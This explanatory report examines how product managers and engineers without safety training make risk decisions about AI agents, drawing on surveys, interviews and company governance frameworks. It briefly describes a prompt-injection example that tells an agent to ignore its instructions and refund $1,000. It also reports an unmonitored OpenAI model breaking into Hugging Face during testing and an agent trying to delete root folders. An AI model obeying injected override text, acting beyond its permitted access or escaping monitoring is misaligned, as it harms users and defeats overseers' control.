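# Safety-critical AI decisions made by product staff without safety training

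## Which product decisions about AI are safety decisions?

Product managers and software engineers decide much of what an AI product can do to its users. They write the system's instructions, choose which company records and payment systems it can access, and set the test score it must reach before release. Companies mostly treat these as product decisions. A product decision is also a safety decision when it changes how likely the product is to harm someone or how severe the harm would be, as many ordinary ones do.

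### Who does what

A product manager sets a product's priorities and coordinates the engineers, designers and others who build it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) describes the role as the dominant form of middle management in software companies. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people who work in product management, only about half of whom gave "product manager" as their role. Earlier studies, which asked engineers and ethicists, described the product manager as a gatekeeper whom worried colleagues have to convince. The product managers in the 2025 interviews saw themselves more as guardrails who uphold standards that senior leaders set and do not feel free to set their own. If both accounts are accurate, each side may think the other is making the decision.

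Product staff are the product managers and generalist engineers who build and ship a product and whose main job is not safety. Generalist engineers write the software and connect its parts. Safety specialists are trained and employed to find, assess and reduce the ways a product can cause harm.

Appendix A of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists who performs which tasks. It includes product managers among the people who design an AI system, software developers among those who deploy it, and product developers among those who monitor it afterwards. It assigns impact assessment to assessors and evaluators. NIST says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. In a small company, one engineer may do all of these tasks.

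Most product staff have never trained a large AI model. A few companies train the big general-purpose models, and many more build products on top of them. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) calls the people who build these products downstream developers. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that a company deploying a model may not recognise that its use carries different risks from those the model's developer had in mind. The model's developer often does not know how customers will use the model, and customers cannot see inside it. One product manager told Smith and colleagues, "I can't tell what biases went into tuning those machines."

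### An agent that can pay refunds and close accounts

A hypothetical online shop has a support chatbot that runs on another company's model and answers questions about deliveries. The product manager now wants it to issue refunds and close accounts on request, because these requests make up most of the support queue. This change would turn the chatbot into an agent, a system in which the language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are software functions that engineers connect to it. The model's developer could not have tested whether this agent closes the wrong account, because the agent cannot close any account until an engineer at the shop connects the tool.

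The terms for discussing this come from older kinds of engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. At the shop, the account-closing tool is a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the guide splits that probability into three parts: exposure to the hazard, whether a harmful event occurs, and the chance to avoid or limit the damage. For the shop, these are how many customers deal with the agent, how often it closes an account it should have left open, and whether the customer finds out in time to reverse the closure. A thirty-day grace period before deletion therefore cuts the risk, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

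A safeguard is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC rank safeguards in a fixed order, with design changes that remove the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. The shop could give the agent no closing tool, only a form that sends the request to a human. It could instead keep the tool and add a confirmation step, or tell users in the chat window that AI makes mistakes. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and risk acceptance is the decision that it is low enough to proceed.

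Safety engineers might not count a closed account as harm, because ISO/IEC limit the word to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, and a lost order history fits that definition poorly. NIST defines harm much more broadly, counting negative impacts on individuals, groups, organizations and society. Usage is moving toward NIST's broader definition. For example, Gao and colleagues point to UL 3115, a 2026 outline from the product-testing body Underwriters Laboratories, which applies safety evaluation to purely digital AI products and gives customer service applications as an example.

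### Accepting a risk without saying so

Formal definitions of risk acceptance require a conscious decision. SNIA's *risk acceptance*, a dictionary entry from a data storage industry association, repeats the international definition, an "informed decision to take a particular risk". OpenSSF's *Risk Acceptance*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, requires the decision to be clearly documented. By either definition, a team that ships a product without thinking about a hazard has not accepted the risk, but its customers are still exposed to it.

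Security managers call one version of this a "pocket veto", in which the security team recommends a fix and management neither pays for it nor goes on record as accepting the risk. Help Net Security's *Don't accept risk with a pocket veto* (2018) borrows the term from the US president's power to kill a bill by leaving it unsigned. The article recommends recording who accepted which risk, when and by what criteria, with a date for review. However, ISC2 (2025), a professional body for security staff, cautions that recording a risk in a memo only postpones it.

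Product staff can make a safety decision without anyone naming the safety problem. Suppose the engineer at the shop finds that the account system has only one level of access, which covers both viewing and closing accounts. Building a narrower level would take another week, so the engineer gives the agent full access. The launch test can also hide a safety decision. The team agrees to release the agent once it handles 98% of test requests correctly. If real requests are as hard as the test ones, the agent will mishandle 200 of the 10,000 refund and closure requests it receives each month. If one in ten of those errors closes an account the owner wanted to keep, 20 people a month will lose their accounts. The team that approved "98% accuracy" might have objected if the same target had been described as "20 wrongful closures a month".

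Software security does this more explicitly. *(Managing) risky business* (Lipner, 2018) describes a "bug bar", a list in which the security team assigns a severity to each kind of flaw before anyone is arguing about a release date. If a team wants to ship with a requirement unmet, a product manager and a security manager of equal rank discuss it. The product manager has the authority to accept the risk, and the security manager makes sure the product manager understands it. Under this model, it is fine for a non-specialist to accept a risk, but the shop has no second person to make sure they understand it.

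ISO/IEC and NIST also differ on whose tolerance counts. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to the current values of society, whereas NIST defines risk tolerance as the readiness of the organization, or whoever else is responsible for the system, to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. The shop may be ready to bear 20 account closures a month because it loses only 20 customers, while those customers lose everything in their accounts.

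### Eight ordinary choices

A trained assessor following ISO/IEC guidance would first identify who will use the product, including vulnerable people, and then its intended use and predictable misuse. The assessor would next identify the hazards at each stage of use, estimate each risk, and add safeguards until the risk is tolerable. The table applies this method to the shop. The job titles are typical, but companies differ.

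| Choice | Who usually makes it | What could go wrong | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any customer writes) | Product manager, with an engineer | Told to "resolve complaints quickly", the agent closes the account of an angry customer who types "I'm done with you" | Which rules must hold even if the model ignores this text? |
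| Tool permissions | Engineer | The agent can close any account, including those of people who are not in the chat | What is the worst single action this access allows, and can anyone undo it? |
| Memory (what the agent keeps between conversations) | Product manager and engineer | A customer claims that a manager pre-approved all refunds, and the agent still believes it next month | Who can plant a false memory, and when does it expire? |
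| Age limits | Product manager, with legal advice | A 12-year-old on a parent's login closes the family account | Which likely users cannot judge the consequences? |
| Confirmation steps | Product manager and designer | The agent asks "Are you sure?" and an impostor clicks yes | Does the person confirming have the knowledge and the right to decide? |
| Logging | Engineer | Nobody can work out why the agent closed an account, or the log itself exposes card details | Could a stranger reconstruct one wrongful closure from this record? |
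| The metric that defines success | Product manager | The metric counts finished conversations, so a wrongful closure registers as a success | How would a harmed customer show up in this number? |
| The threshold for withdrawing the change | Product manager and on-call engineer | Customers without accounts cannot log in to complain, and complaints never reach the threshold | Who would notice, how soon, and who may switch it off? |

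The first two rows depend on each other in a way that is easy to miss without training. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes prompt injection, an attack in which text from outside the company is written to override the system's instructions. The sample attack in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is a customer message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. Suppose the shop's system prompt forbids refunds above $100. That rule is also only text, and the model may not follow it. A $100 limit in the refund tool's code holds whatever the model does. A product manager who has not learned the difference will believe the limit is in place in both cases.

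The same OpenAI guide is a fair sample of the help available, since it is written for product and engineering teams. It advises them to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It also recommends human oversight of large refunds, cancelled orders and payments until confidence in the agent grows. This is sensible advice, but readers are left with the hard part of deciding what counts as large and whose confidence matters. The guide suggests starting with data privacy and content safety, then adding safeguards as real failures turn up, whereas an ISO/IEC assessor would look for hazards before release. Its example guardrail code for a customer-support agent detects customers who are thinking of cancelling their subscriptions, which protects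 the company's revenue but would not help a customer whose account the agent had closed by mistake.

### Three kinds of training that surveys confuse

Safety training means learning to find hazards, estimate risk and choose safeguards. AI-tool training teaches people to use AI products or build with them, for instance how to write a clear system prompt or connect a refund tool. Ethics courses teach principles such as fairness and transparency. An engineer could complete a lot of AI-tool and ethics training without ever having to consider whether anyone can reopen a closed account.

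Surveys tend not to separate safety training from other training in responsible AI. In a survey by Smith and colleagues, 42.6% of respondents selected "Take ethical / responsible AI trainings" as something they had done to use generative AI responsibly. That option could cover a day of hazard analysis or a twenty-minute video about company values. In another question, 39.3% selected "lack of training" as a challenge, but the kind of training was not specified.

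Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) draw more careful distinctions in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They separate awareness that responsible AI exists and matters, the knowledge and training needed to act on it, and attitudes, meaning how much people value it relative to speed or accuracy. The knowledge gaps they describe are mostly about fairness metrics, model interpretation methods and privacy techniques. This knowledge is useful, but little of it would help someone decide who may close an account.

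People mean different things by "safety." When Gao and colleagues asked developers about AI safety, one mentioned answers that were offensive or broke local law, and another mentioned privacy and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). If a researcher asks only "have you had safety training?", the share who say yes will be hard to interpret.

### Not knowing, not looking, and going ahead anyway

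Suppose that a month after its release, the agent closes a woman's account at the request of her former partner, who still has her password. The team had released the agent with no check on who was asking. The product manager could have played one of three quite different roles in this.

The product manager may not have known that checking for shared and stolen logins is standard. One interviewee told Smith and colleagues that many people shipping AI features "don't even know how to conceptualize risk".

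The product manager may instead have known enough about shared logins to spot the problem in a minute, but never looked. This lack of attention often comes from assuming that someone else has checked. Smith and colleagues found that assumption mostly in larger, more specialised companies, where one product manager described "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

The product manager may instead have seen the problem and shipped anyway because of contrary incentives: an identity check would have taken three weeks, and the quarterly target counted automated closures. In the same interviews, a product manager described promotions and rewards as "very tied to shipping stuff". Shipping with a known risk is not always wrong, since customers also lose something by waiting three more weeks for refunds. It is a bad decision when the team would have waited if not for its own target,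 and the customer bears the loss.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), who interviewed developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*, use different categories: awareness, motivation and ability. Ability includes cases where teams want to act but have no dependable safeguard to use.

Nobody can say with much confidence how often each cause is to blame. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents reported a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, and 37.0% reported a lack of incentives. But 27.4% chose "none". The first and last figures add up to more than 100%, so either some respondents chose both answers or one of the figures is wrong. The survey also had no option for people who assumed somebody else had checked. The wider literature does not settle the question either. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 papers reporting that even people assigned to responsible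 AI work lack expertise and training, and more than 120 reporting that companies give such work low priority. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A course can supply missing knowledge, and a well-timed question can prompt a busy person to check for safety risks. Neither helps much when a product manager has already considered the risks but has a target to meet. That case requires changing the target or giving the decision to someone else. In practice, the causes also overlap, because someone who expects the answer to a safety question to delay the launch has an incentive not to ask it.

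## How much risk judgment falls to product staff, and how prepared are they?

No study found so far measures what share of risk decisions product staff make. To find out, a researcher would have to follow a sample of product changes at several companies and record who made each choice that altered the risk, including choices nobody thought of as risky at the time. The existing studies, which ask people to describe their own work, give good reason to think that product staff make many of these decisions with little guidance.

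### Counting the specialists

Comparing staff numbers would be a cruder way to measure the same thing. A company with one safety specialist for every 200 product staff could not have a specialist look closely at most changes. However, nobody seems to have published such a ratio for any AI company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives the nearest figure, an estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers between them. The estimate is rough, partly because Anthropic and xAI disclose too little about their technical staff, and it does not count safety researchers separately.

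A ratio would also mean less than it once did, because AI models now do some of the reviewing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' actions a week, and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These figures cover agents used in research and development, so they do not describe product launch decisions. But they do show that the number of safety specialists Anthropic employs is a poor guide to how much of this activity people have reviewed.

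### Who took part in the studies

Only Smith and colleagues set out to study product managers, using a survey and interviews. Their 25 interviewees all worked in the United States and had product management titles, and about a quarter were directors. A large technology company in California passed the invitation to its employees and partners, with a promise that it would not see the data. Google funded the study.

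The survey had looser entry criteria. Smith and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Anyone employed in product management could take part if they used generative AI at work, even if only to draft emails with ChatGPT, so many respondents may never have shipped an AI feature. Of the respondents, 49% were product managers, 24% worked in product marketing and under 8% were product engineers. The World Economic Forum (2025) nevertheless described the survey as covering "more than 300 global product managers".

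The other studies mostly asked people who build the products. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 people at IBM who had worked on AI agents, including eight software developers, eight AI engineers and seven research scientists. None had the title of product manager. All had already done some work on their agents' risks, so they were probably more alert to risk than the average developer.

Gao and colleagues analysed 16 interviews with people who build software on top of existing AI models, a survey of 86 more, and 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and interviewed 13 of them. The other interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts.

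van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people about how they test products built on language models. The group included designers, software engineers, data scientists, researchers and two people from marketing, and their products ranged from a creative writing assistant to tools for law enforcement. The interviews took place between February and May 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, though the organizational problems that these people described do not obviously depend on how good the model is.

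### Gatekeepers or guardrails?

Smith and colleagues trace the view of product managers as gatekeepers partly to two 2023 studies. Ali and colleagues found that company ethicists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. Widder and colleagues found that software engineers saw product managers as the decision-makers they had to convince before they could act on an ethical concern.

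The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed relied on other teams to bring ethical issues to their attention, and often left the decisions to more senior managers. This is diffused responsibility, where many people share a duty and each can assume that somebody else is handling it. Smith and colleagues ask who ends up deciding if engineers think product managers do and product managers think their bosses do.

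Neither group is neutral. An engineer will remember the product manager who said no, and a product manager has some reason to say that the real authority sits higher up. Smith and colleagues found that expensive practices, such as audits, were more common where the company offered incentives for them, which supports the "guardrails" view. That suggests a product manager cannot run an audit alone, but it does not show that a product manager cannot hold back a feature or ask for a confirmation step. At the online shop from the previous section, the product manager may have had no budget for outside testers but could still have decided not to let the agent close accounts by itself. The gatekeeper account probably fits decisions like this one, which cost little, better, and the guardrail account fits expensive ones. Smith and colleagues warn against using their findings to expect less of product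 managers.

Engineers pass responsibility along too. At IBM, 15 of the 35 interviewees said they took limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. "I'm the tech guy," one told Lee and colleagues, adding that regulation was "not really my concern". Another had built an agent on a different team's tool and found a vulnerability in the tool, but fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to work around it.

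The best-known finding from the product manager survey is that 76.6% of respondents were unsure what responsible use of AI looks like. This is weaker evidence of diffused responsibility than it seems, because it doesn't measure whether they knew who was responsible. Only 17.2% chose a separate option about unclear expectations or relevance to their own role. As the previous section noted, the 76.6% also conflicts with the 27.4% who reported no challenges. Unless the table contains an error, at least 12 people ticked both options.

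A more useful question on the survey form listed "work with colleagues whose job responsibilities are related to supporting AI fairness or responsibility" among the actions that respondents could tick. The published results leave this option out, though it would have given at least a rough idea of how often product staff consult a specialist.

### How many lack training?

Estimates of how many people lack the necessary knowledge depend heavily on how researchers asked. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 39.3% picked lack of training from a list of challenges. Gao and colleagues instead asked developers whether they agreed that knowledge gaps made it hard to deal with AI failures, and 86% did. But those respondents tended to agree with all 11 challenges listed, none of which averaged below 3.7 out of 5. In the interviews, where people had to raise the subject themselves, only three of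 16 mentioned a knowledge gap. The safest conclusion is that the problem is common, but its extent is unknown.

It is also hard to count how many staff have been trained. The 42.6% who had taken "ethical / responsible AI trainings" could have meant almost anything by that, as the previous section explained. Smith and colleagues asked respondents whether they had any formal training in using generative AI responsibly, what it was and when they received it, but the paper does not report the answers.

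People's practices may be a better sign of preparation than their courses. In the same survey, the most common practice was considering and protecting data privacy, at 46.9%. Only 14.2% had done adversarial testing, or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. About a fifth had taken none of the listed actions. The low share for adversarial testing is worrying because it is the listed practice closest to looking for hazards. However, nobody would expect a product marketer to run such tests before using a chatbot to write slogans, and the paper does not give a separate figure for people who build AI products.

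The 35 IBM developers did build agents, and nine of them said that agents were too new for their organization to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. One described having to "learn on your own" with "zero resources available". Another said that few senior colleagues had built agents and that "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". Ten had trouble assessing their agents' risks, for instance because they lacked examples of correct behaviour to test against. IBM had an internal AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools at the time, but Lee and colleagues did not examine how well these covered agents, so some guidance may have existed without reaching the people who needed it.

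Written rules, where they exist, do not always help. One developer told Gao and colleagues that company policy banned any "untrusted third-party library" without making clear what counted as untrusted, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. In the survey, 79% agreed that unclear policy was a challenge. Rules also varied widely between companies. One interviewee had to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while another's small team relied on a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

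Many teams have no specialist to ask. In the same survey, 83% agreed that a shortage of people made it hard to deal with AI failures, and one interviewee said, "you don't have any specialist for the AI safety". Where specialists are available, product staff seem to listen to them. A developer who handled customer data took privacy questions to the legal or compliance team and said, "if they say no, I just stop". At IBM, the cybersecurity team flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which could have wrecked the computer it ran on. Both examples involve privacy or security, fields in which companies have long employed specialists. It is less clear whom the shop's engineer would ask about an agent that might close the wrong account.

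### Does a company policy make testing fourteen times more likely?

Smith and colleagues also examined whether responsible practices were more common in some workplaces than in others. They asked respondents whether their organization had clear incentives, written principles, a policy on generative AI, and leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI. They compared the answers with the same respondents' practices, adjusting for company size and industry. They reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread.

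The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 people in 100 do adversarial testing, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the behaviour is rare in both groups.

The largest odds ratio was 14.44, between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to fourteen times more likely", which is wrong because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for people with a policy, which is a probability of 43%. In this example, they are between eight and nine times as likely to do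 the testing.

The mistake is larger for common practices. The odds ratio between having principles and taking responsible-AI training was 7.06. If 30% of people without principles had taken the training, the same calculation gives about 75% for people with them, which is two and a half times the rate, not seven times. The 5% and 30% are invented because the paper does not give the rates for each group.

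The associations are still substantial, ranging from 1.94 to 4.42 for committed leadership, 1.83 to 7.06 for principles, and 2.20 to 14.44 for policies, depending on the practice. The interviews suggest one way leadership could matter. A product manager said that when leaders set the expectation "that we're not gonna be cowboys about this", other people feel free to say what worries them.

Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting data privacy and building transparency, for example by documenting a dataset. Smith and colleagues suggest that one person can do these two things cheaply and without permission, whereas audits and adversarial testing need money and support from management. This is plausible, but a survey of 303 people could easily miss a modest effect, so incentives may still affect these two practices.

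The 14.44 figure also rests on only about 43 respondents who had done adversarial testing, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A bigger problem is that each respondent described both their workplace and their own behaviour, at a single point in time. People who run adversarial tests are more likely than colleagues in marketing to know that their company has a policy. A company might also write its policy after it starts testing, or do both because a large customer insisted. Smith and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why some associations are so much larger than others. The figure therefore does not show that adopting a policy would lead to more testing.

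### Which risks get attention

To see how developers set priorities, Lee and colleagues asked each IBM participant to rank five risks and explain their ranking. The risks were drawn at random from those the participant had already rated as relevant to their own product. Participants most often considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task (14 people), put users off (13) or cause serious failures once the product was live (12). Eleven mentioned regulation, and nine mentioned business goals or clients' concerns.

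Ranking risks by their effect on the product often gives a sensible answer. One developer's agent handled credit card questions, where a made-up answer would hurt both the customer and the business. The method goes wrong when the customer's interests differ from those of the business. Another developer gave low priority to the risk of an agent exploiting its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". At the shop, wrongly closing an account that had not bought anything for a year would barely affect sales, so this method would rank the mistake near the bottom even if the account held the only copy of somebody's receipts.

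Some of the reasoning was closer to how a safety specialist might think. One developer ranked leaks of confidential data high because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Others ranked a risk lower because they trusted the underlying technology, which can be reasonable if they have tested it. One said that the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models", but a specialist would want to know how the team had checked.

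Developers mentioned the burden of safeguards more often than any of this. Of the 35 developers, 22 said that safeguards added engineering work, which continued after launch because new attacks kept appearing. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with business priorities and nine that there was not enough time. One developer said of the trade-off between tools and safety, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". These developers knew about the safeguards and could describe their drawbacks, so lack of knowledge was not their main obstacle.

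These counts record only who raised a subject in conversation, so although nine people complained about missing guidance, the other 26 may have lacked it too. Since everyone worked at IBM, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether developers put the product first because of IBM's incentives, the kind of agents they build, or a way of thinking that developers share everywhere. A start-up with no ethics board might do worse, and a company with fewer corporate clients might worry less about confidential data and more about something else. Finding out would require repeating the ranking exercise elsewhere.

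Gao and colleagues provide a partial check from outside any one company. They sorted the 874 incidents by the concerns developers had raised in interviews, so developers' worries can be compared with what gets reported. An incident could fall into more than one category.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
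| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |

The two concerns that developers rated most important are the two least common in this table. This is partly because the database relies on news coverage, and journalists are much more likely to hear about a rude chatbot than a flawed dataset. The importance scores are also too close together for their order to mean much. The mismatch is harder to explain for irresponsible or unintended use, which developers gave the lowest score in the survey, yet which appears in almost a third of the incidents. One example is employers dismissing staff based solely on an AI system's output.

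Of the 16 interviewees, 14 described testing for failures, but only three described working out who the users would be and what might be sensitive for them. The ISO/IEC guide tells assessors to begin with that step. A team that skips it can test a product thoroughly and still miss what happens when unintended users adopt the product or intended users misuse it.

### Testing by feel

Many teams begin testing with what practitioners call a "vibe check", in which they try some prompts and see whether the answers feel right. Twelve of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed started this way, and only three of them could clearly explain what they did. One designer used a spreadsheet, running the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and scoring each answer out of ten.

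van der Maden and colleagues defend the practice. They argue that fixed measures often miss what matters in open-ended text, and that researchers should help teams make their informal checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. One engineer found standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product at hand. For judging whether a chatbot sounds patronising, a careful reader probably is the best instrument available.

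Casual testing can easily miss rare harms. In the example from the previous section, the shop's agent wrongly closes one account for every 500 requests. An engineer who tried 100 typical requests would have about an 82% chance of seeing no wrongful closures, in which case the agent would seem fine. To find the problem, the engineer would have to test for it deliberately, for example by writing requests from angry customers who do not actually want to leave.

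Better-funded companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% reported proper ways of evaluating their products, and 46.5% said they chose their measures ad hoc.

Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had difficulty turning test results into improvements. A low score does not show whether the fault lies in the instructions, the model or the search system that supplies the model with documents. Changing one thing at a time helps to find the fault, but it is slow, and some teams found it easier to start again.

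A launch decision requires agreement on what score is too low. One interviewee worked on the governance of case management software at a company with more than 500 staff. The company measured "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents supported the answers. It chose this measure largely because it was the one colleagues were "rejecting the least". The interviewee asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, but reported that "no one answers". The team had not decided whether a bad score on this safety-relevant measure would be grounds for stopping the product.

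Another interviewee, a data scientist, had a better method, system-theoretic process analysis, which comes from safety engineering. The team lists the outcomes it must prevent, works out which hazards could lead to them, turns these into requirements for the product and writes tests for each requirement. A failed test shows which requirement the product does not meet, so the team can step in at once. This is close to what safety training would teach, and nobody else in the study described anything like it.

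It did not give the data scientist the power to delay a release. When test results arrived late in development, the usual response was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Afterwards, the data scientist said, a team is "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". Security managers would recognise this pattern, in which fixes are put off indefinitely and nobody has to sign off on the risk.

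## Who has the last word before an AI product changes?

When a member of a product team spots a risk but cannot delay the release, someone else has to decide what happens. Large companies usually have a process for this. Someone sorts the proposed change by how risky it looks, and the team building it completes a self-assessment. If the self-assessment suggests a serious risk, the team escalates the change to specialists. If the team and the specialists cannot agree, a senior executive decides.

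Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* on its work in 2024 describes a route of this kind. Privacy experts from several departments assessed each project before launch and could require changes. Disagreements went to product and policy leaders, and ultimately to the chief executive. Meta put about 1,400 products, features and data practices through this process each month, so the chief executive can have seen very few of them. Meta also checked that engineers had built the safeguards they had agreed to, which a smaller company could easily skip. At the online shop, this check would show whether the engineer had put the $100 refund limit in the refund tool's code or only in the system prompt.

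The early sorting matters most, because whoever does it decides which changes the specialists see. Suppose the shop uses a form that asks whether a change collects new personal data, brings in a new supplier or targets children. Letting the agent close accounts does none of these, so the product manager can honestly answer "no" to all three questions, and the change goes through as low risk.

### What the AI companies' safety frameworks cover

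The companies that train the largest models have published formal rules for a much rarer kind of decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or greatly speed up AI research. Staff test the model and write one report on its abilities and, if those are dangerous enough, another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

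OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. The company says the group cannot "filibuster", so its leaders may decide without the group. In Lipner's "bug bar" arrangement, the product manager also has the final say, but the security manager has equal rank. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, appoint the advisory group's members for one year at a time, so an adviser who wants another term has some reason not to object too often.

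Few product changes reach this group. In the framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Every frontier model OpenAI plans to release goes through the process, but a new feature or model update does so only if it might create a severe risk that existing safeguards do not address. The advisory group settles unclear cases, so a product team cannot simply declare its own change exempt. But a change to what a chatbot remembers, or to how warmly it talks, would normally fall outside the framework. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework too, through its rules on model behaviour and its usage policies.

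In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It also covers manipulation such as election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory. When OpenAI accepts a risk under this framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This comes close to the informed, documented risk acceptance that the formal definitions require. For who decides, the new document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach.

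Neither framework would catch the shop's 20 wrongful account closures a month. Both are also poorly suited to catching a harm that is small for each person but affects millions, because they concentrate on catastrophes.

Other companies have made similar choices. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares 12 company policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both versions date from 2025, so the current ones may differ. The policies typically name abilities that would create severe risks and promise extra safeguards once a model has them. METR also lists accountability as a common element, meaning companies intend to have people inside and outside the company check that they follow the policy. An ordinary change to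 age limits or confirmation steps would probably fall outside these policies too.

OpenAI's framework is about to change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI employs many people to predict what its models can do, so specialists evidently make sorting errors too. The company now requires new monitoring on its most capable training runs, even though this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

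The old framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, no earlier model had received that rating.

It is less clear how OpenAI now organises the specialists who do these assessments. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both accounts describe senior staff inside existing teams each looking after a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team has a complete overview any more. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, so at least one person should still have one.

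### Meta's instant decisions

Most launch decisions concern ordinary changes, and Meta has changed how it makes them. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond reported for the US broadcaster NPR in May 2025 that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, several of them anonymous.

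Previously, a change to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could not reach billions of users until risk assessors approved it. In the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve a new kind of risk or those on which the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and according to Allyn and Bond, product teams choose whether to request it.

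Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts". He said the company neither evaluates them mainly on privacy nor gives them incentives to prioritise it. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Krieger left before the new system arrived, so he was judging its design rather than its results. Meta says that privacy is a "core component" of performance evaluation for its engineering teams. This does not refute what he said about incentives, because Meta also evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch and has not published how much each counts.

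In response, Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Yet the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These accounts can both be true, because a change that affects young people, such as a new font on a teenager's settings page, may carry almost no risk. But a person or system still has to notice when a later change to that page is risky.

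Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller defence to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. In his account, people write rules in advance for the parts of a decision that don't need discussion, such as deleting data, and software then applies them. Anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so he and NPR describe much the same process and disagree mainly about whether AI is deciding anything.

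If Sherman is right, a review is only as good as the rules and the information the team provides. A data deletion rule, for example, works well only if the team remembers everywhere its product stores data, including the error logs that contain customers' messages.

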